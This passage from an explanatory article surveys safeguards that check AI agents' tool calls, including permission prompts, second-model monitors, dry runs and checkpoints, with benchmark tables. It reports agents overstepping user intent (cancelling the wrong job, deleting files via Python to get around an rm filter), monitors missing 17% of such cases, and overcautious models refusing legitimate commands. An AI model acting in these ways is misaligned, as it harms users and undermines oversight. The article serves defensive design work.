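The same article describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but that does not explain the decline.

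Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

Asking users for confirmation at better times can reduce the burden on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that weighs the time a user spends checking an agent's work against the time needed to redo steps after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, confirming at the points the model chose reduced average task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. However, the model assumes the user can correct every mistake and redo the steps, so an irreversible step needs its own confirmation wherever it falls in the schedule.

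Developers should reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, and set a threshold for asking that suits each action. An airline's system can ask for confirmation more readily than a coding agent can, because a traveller may change a flight only a few times a year and has little chance to form a habit of approving automatically.

### Checks that catch a misparse and checks that limit its damage

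The system can apply several safeguards to a proposed command, but only those that compare the command or its effect with the request can catch a misparse.

| Safeguard | Can it catch a misparse? | What it does for the seat change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the command with the request | Yes | Shows that `switchFlight` does not assign seats |
| Dry run | Only if someone compares the predicted effect with the request | Shows that the departure time would change |
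| Narrow permissions | No | Stops a cancellation but must allow flight changes |
| Delayed or reversible execution | No, but leaves time for someone to notice | Keeps the old flight available for a while |
| Confirmation before an irreversible action | Yes, if the user notices | Lets the traveller reject the flight change |

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) introduced auto mode, in which a second model compares the agent's commands with the user's request. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad command approved. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block such guesses.

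In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were meant to be obvious. The seat change is more like the 52 real cases, because the traveller did ask for a change to the booking.

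When auto mode blocks a command, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. This is sensible when one exists, but none of the airline's available actions can change a seat, and a later attempt might get past the check. The airline's software should therefore tell the traveller it can't fulfil the request as soon as it determines that no action would work.

A dry run can reveal errors in a command's effect that are hard to see in its text, such as a cleanup script that would delete 48,000 working files. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, in which the agent's commands actually run, but their changes go into a separate layer. The user's files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. The agent can inspect the effect of each command and return to an earlier state, but it cannot make its changes final.

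Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less with it. The method does not work for actions that have effects outside the filesystem, such as sending an email, or for reading secrets, so these actions need permission beforehand.

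Permissions are most reliable when they restrict what an agent can affect, not which commands it can write. Zhong and colleagues describe filters that blocked the deletion command `rm`, which agents could bypass by deleting files through Python. A rule on the files applies to both methods. PocketOS's database would have been safe if the token had only allowed changes to web addresses. But permissions can't prevent the airline system's misparse, because the system needs permission to change flights when travellers ask.

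Permissions can also depend on what the user said. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and compares the effect of an action with the user's restrictions. When the monitor blocked both the violations it found and the cases it could not determine, an agent using Llama 3.1 8B carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. However, the monitor can only enforce clear restrictions, and a traveller who asks for a seat is unlikely to specify that the flight must stay the same.

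*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that require little work from users, define rules precisely and enforce them with ordinary code. Commercial agents mostly either prompt users constantly or rely on checks by another model.

Reversible execution helps with every kind of mistake, including those that no other safeguard detects. Of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their data, 40% involved a permanent loss. A 48-hour recovery period like Railway's would prevent many such losses, but only if someone notices the mistake in time.

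### A checkpoint around each tool

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian combine several of these safeguards in a checkpoint, which is software that checks each tool call whatever the model has concluded. In *Designing for Doubt*, published in June 2026, they match each of their three reasons for pausing with a check and a reply:

- **Specification gap.** A required detail is missing, as when a manager says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and two employees are called Sarah. The software blocks the call and the agent asks for the missing details.
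- **Authority gap.** The action is binding and the user has not explicitly approved it. A separate model reads the conversation, without the agent's reasoning, to determine whether the user has. If not, the agent states what it will do and asks for approval.
- **Verification gap.** The agent cannot confirm the state of the system, for instance whether a server has restarted. The software checks up to five times, and if the result is still unclear, the agent reports the problem or hands over.

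The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about personnel records and computer operations, then had a language model produce variations, for a total of 144. The agent should pause in 120 of them and act in 24. They tested seven models in three setups. The first had a basic prompt that told the agent not to delay, the second a prompt that advised caution, and the third a cautious prompt plus the checkpoint. The table shows four of the models, in percent:

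| Model | Setup | Paused when it should | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic prompt | 53.3 | 79.2 |
| | Cautious prompt | 83.3 | 4.2 |
| | Checkpoint | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Basic prompt | 61.7 | 29.2 |
| | Cautious prompt | 75.8 | 8.3 |
| | Checkpoint | 90.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic prompt | 80.0 | 45.8 |
| | Cautious prompt | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| | Checkpoint | 90.8 | 91.7 |
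| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic prompt | 50.8 | 91.7 |
| | Cautious prompt | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| | Checkpoint | 87.5 | 75.0 |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o acted in only one of the 24 cases where the user had already given approval. The checkpoint appears to solve this problem, but that setup also instructed the agent to proceed if the user had already approved the action. No setup tested this instruction without the checkpoint, so the instruction may account for part of the improvement in the last column.

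The first column counts a warning that the agent could not verify a result as a pause, even though the action may already have happened. The researchers attribute the checkpoint's remaining failures to agents that stopped by themselves without calling a tool, so those runs were not necessarily harmful.

The seat change doesn't exactly fit any of the three gaps. The `switchFlight` call would have all the details it needs, and the software would then confirm that the flight had changed. Only the approval check could stop the call, because the traveller never agreed to change flights. The developers could add a fourth check for whether the tool can do what the user asked.

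### Separating the proposal from the approval

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, apply more detailed checks to the in-car assistant in CAR-bench. One model proposes what to do, and a separate harness reviews the proposal before anything reaches the driver or the car:

1. A language model converts the car's written policy into rules that software can check. It does this once for each policy.
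2. The assistant's model drafts a reply, a set of tool calls or both.
3. The harness runs 25 checks written in ordinary code. For example, the draft can use a location's identifier only if an earlier tool result contained it.
4. The harness estimates the state of the car after the proposed actions and works out what else the policy requires.
5. A language model reviews any uncertain findings. It can dismiss them but can't overrule the definite ones.
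6. The assistant's model revises the draft, and the harness checks it again, up to a set number of rounds.

In one example, the policy requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open. If the draft only turns on the air conditioning, the harness returns it with the two missing commands.

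Some checks cover what the assistant tells the driver. It can't say it has closed the windows unless it has called the tool that closes them. It also can't refuse to report a window's position until it has tried the tool that reads it, which prevents one kind of false refusal.

Bouchekir and colleagues tested the system on 30 hidden tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant's model. It solved 80.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. But it solved only 53.3% in all three attempts, one task more than the baseline's 50.0%. The harness also increased the assistant's time per turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds and used more than four times as many tokens.

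The system did best when the car lacked something the assistant needed, solving all ten of those tasks at least once and seven of them every time. It did worst on ambiguous requests, solving only four of ten every time. According to the paper, code can check whether the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

The published algorithm also releases the draft after a final revision without checking it again. This may be acceptable for adjusting the air conditioning, but a harness for bookings should withhold any command that still fails a check.

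Most of the coded checks would not help with the seat change, because the flight number would come from an earlier search, the booking would exist and every parameter would have the right type. A rule that requires a "yes" before any flight change would pause the command and give the traveller time to object.

### How well models serve as the gate

Ordinary code can't judge what a request means, so a model has to make part of the decision. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well five models do this for spoken commands in a car. Each model received the command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and a list of available tools. It chose one of seven decisions: execute, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's manual controls, start an emergency response, or make no tool call because no suitable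 tool exists.

The right decision on a request can depend on the situation as well as the words. If a passenger says "Unlock all doors" in a parked car, the system should ask for confirmation, but at highway speed it may be right to refuse. The researchers wrote 202 scenarios and labelled the right decision for each themselves, without independent labellers. The right decision was to execute in 41 scenarios, and the necessary tool was missing in 28.

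| Model | Right decision, all 202 (%) | Executed wrongly, of 161 | Refused wrongly, of 41 | Recognised a missing tool, of 28 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1 | 3 | 0 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1 | 2 | 0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 2 | 2 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 22 | 1 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 6 | 17 | 0.0 |

The three larger models seldom executed a command they should have withheld. Most of their mistakes confused one of the other six decisions with another, so the driver would get the wrong reply but the car would do nothing wrong. With so few scenarios, though, their true rate of wrong executions could be as high as 4% or 5%.

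With only general safety advice in its prompt, Llama 3.2 3B never executed a command wrongly, but it refused all 41 commands it should have executed. Detailed rules reduced those refusals to 17 and led to six wrong executions.

These results probably overstate how well the models would handle seat 23A. The tool lists in Afroze and colleagues' examples name broad functions such as climate, media and door locks, which are less likely than `switchFlight` to be mistaken for a missing tool.

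Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate code should check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any function runs. This code can keep the doors locked at highway speed even if the model issues a command to open them. It can't do the same for the seat change, so the airline depends more on the model's judgement than the car does, and relies on the traveller to notice if the model is wrong.

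### The seat change from start to finish

Suppose the airline adopts a complete design and a traveller with a 10am flight types "Change my seat to 23A". If every stage fails, the request passes through all of them:

| Stage | What it receives | What should happen | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request detector | The request and the five actions | It finds no action for seats, and the traveller gets a refusal that names the limit | The request goes to the parser |
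| Parser | The request, the booking and the five actions | It answers "none of these" | It proposes `switchFlight` to the 8am flight |
| Coded checks | The command and the airline's records | The command passes because the flight is real and the ticket allows changes | These checks cannot catch this error even when they work |
| Second model | The request, the command and the five actions | It rejects the command, finds that no other would work and triggers the refusal | The command goes to a dry run |
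| Dry run | The command and the live booking | It shows that the departure would move from 10am to 8am | The traveller has less chance of noticing the mistake |
| Confirmation | The traveller sees the request beside the predicted effect | The traveller says no, and the system refuses or hands over | The booking software changes the flight |
| Reversible execution | The completed change | The airline keeps the old place for an hour and sends a notice, so the traveller can reverse the change | The traveller may find out at the airport |

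Suppose the detector and the parser together stop 60% of seat requests, the second model stops 80% of the rest, and travellers reject half of the commands that remain. If these checks failed independently, 4% of seat requests would still change a flight. The share could be higher because changing a seat is similar to changing a flight, which can cause the detector, the parser and the second model to fail on the same requests. A second model from another company may help, since Richardson's judges from different companies made different mistakes. The traveller is the most independent check because they know what they wanted.

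Each stage can also stop supported requests by mistake. If three stages each stopped 3% of them independently, the system would refuse or delay about 9% of supported requests. The airline can limit this by running the later stages only for purchases, cancellations and flight changes. A request for a flight's status can run after the first check, because a wrong answer does the traveller little harm.
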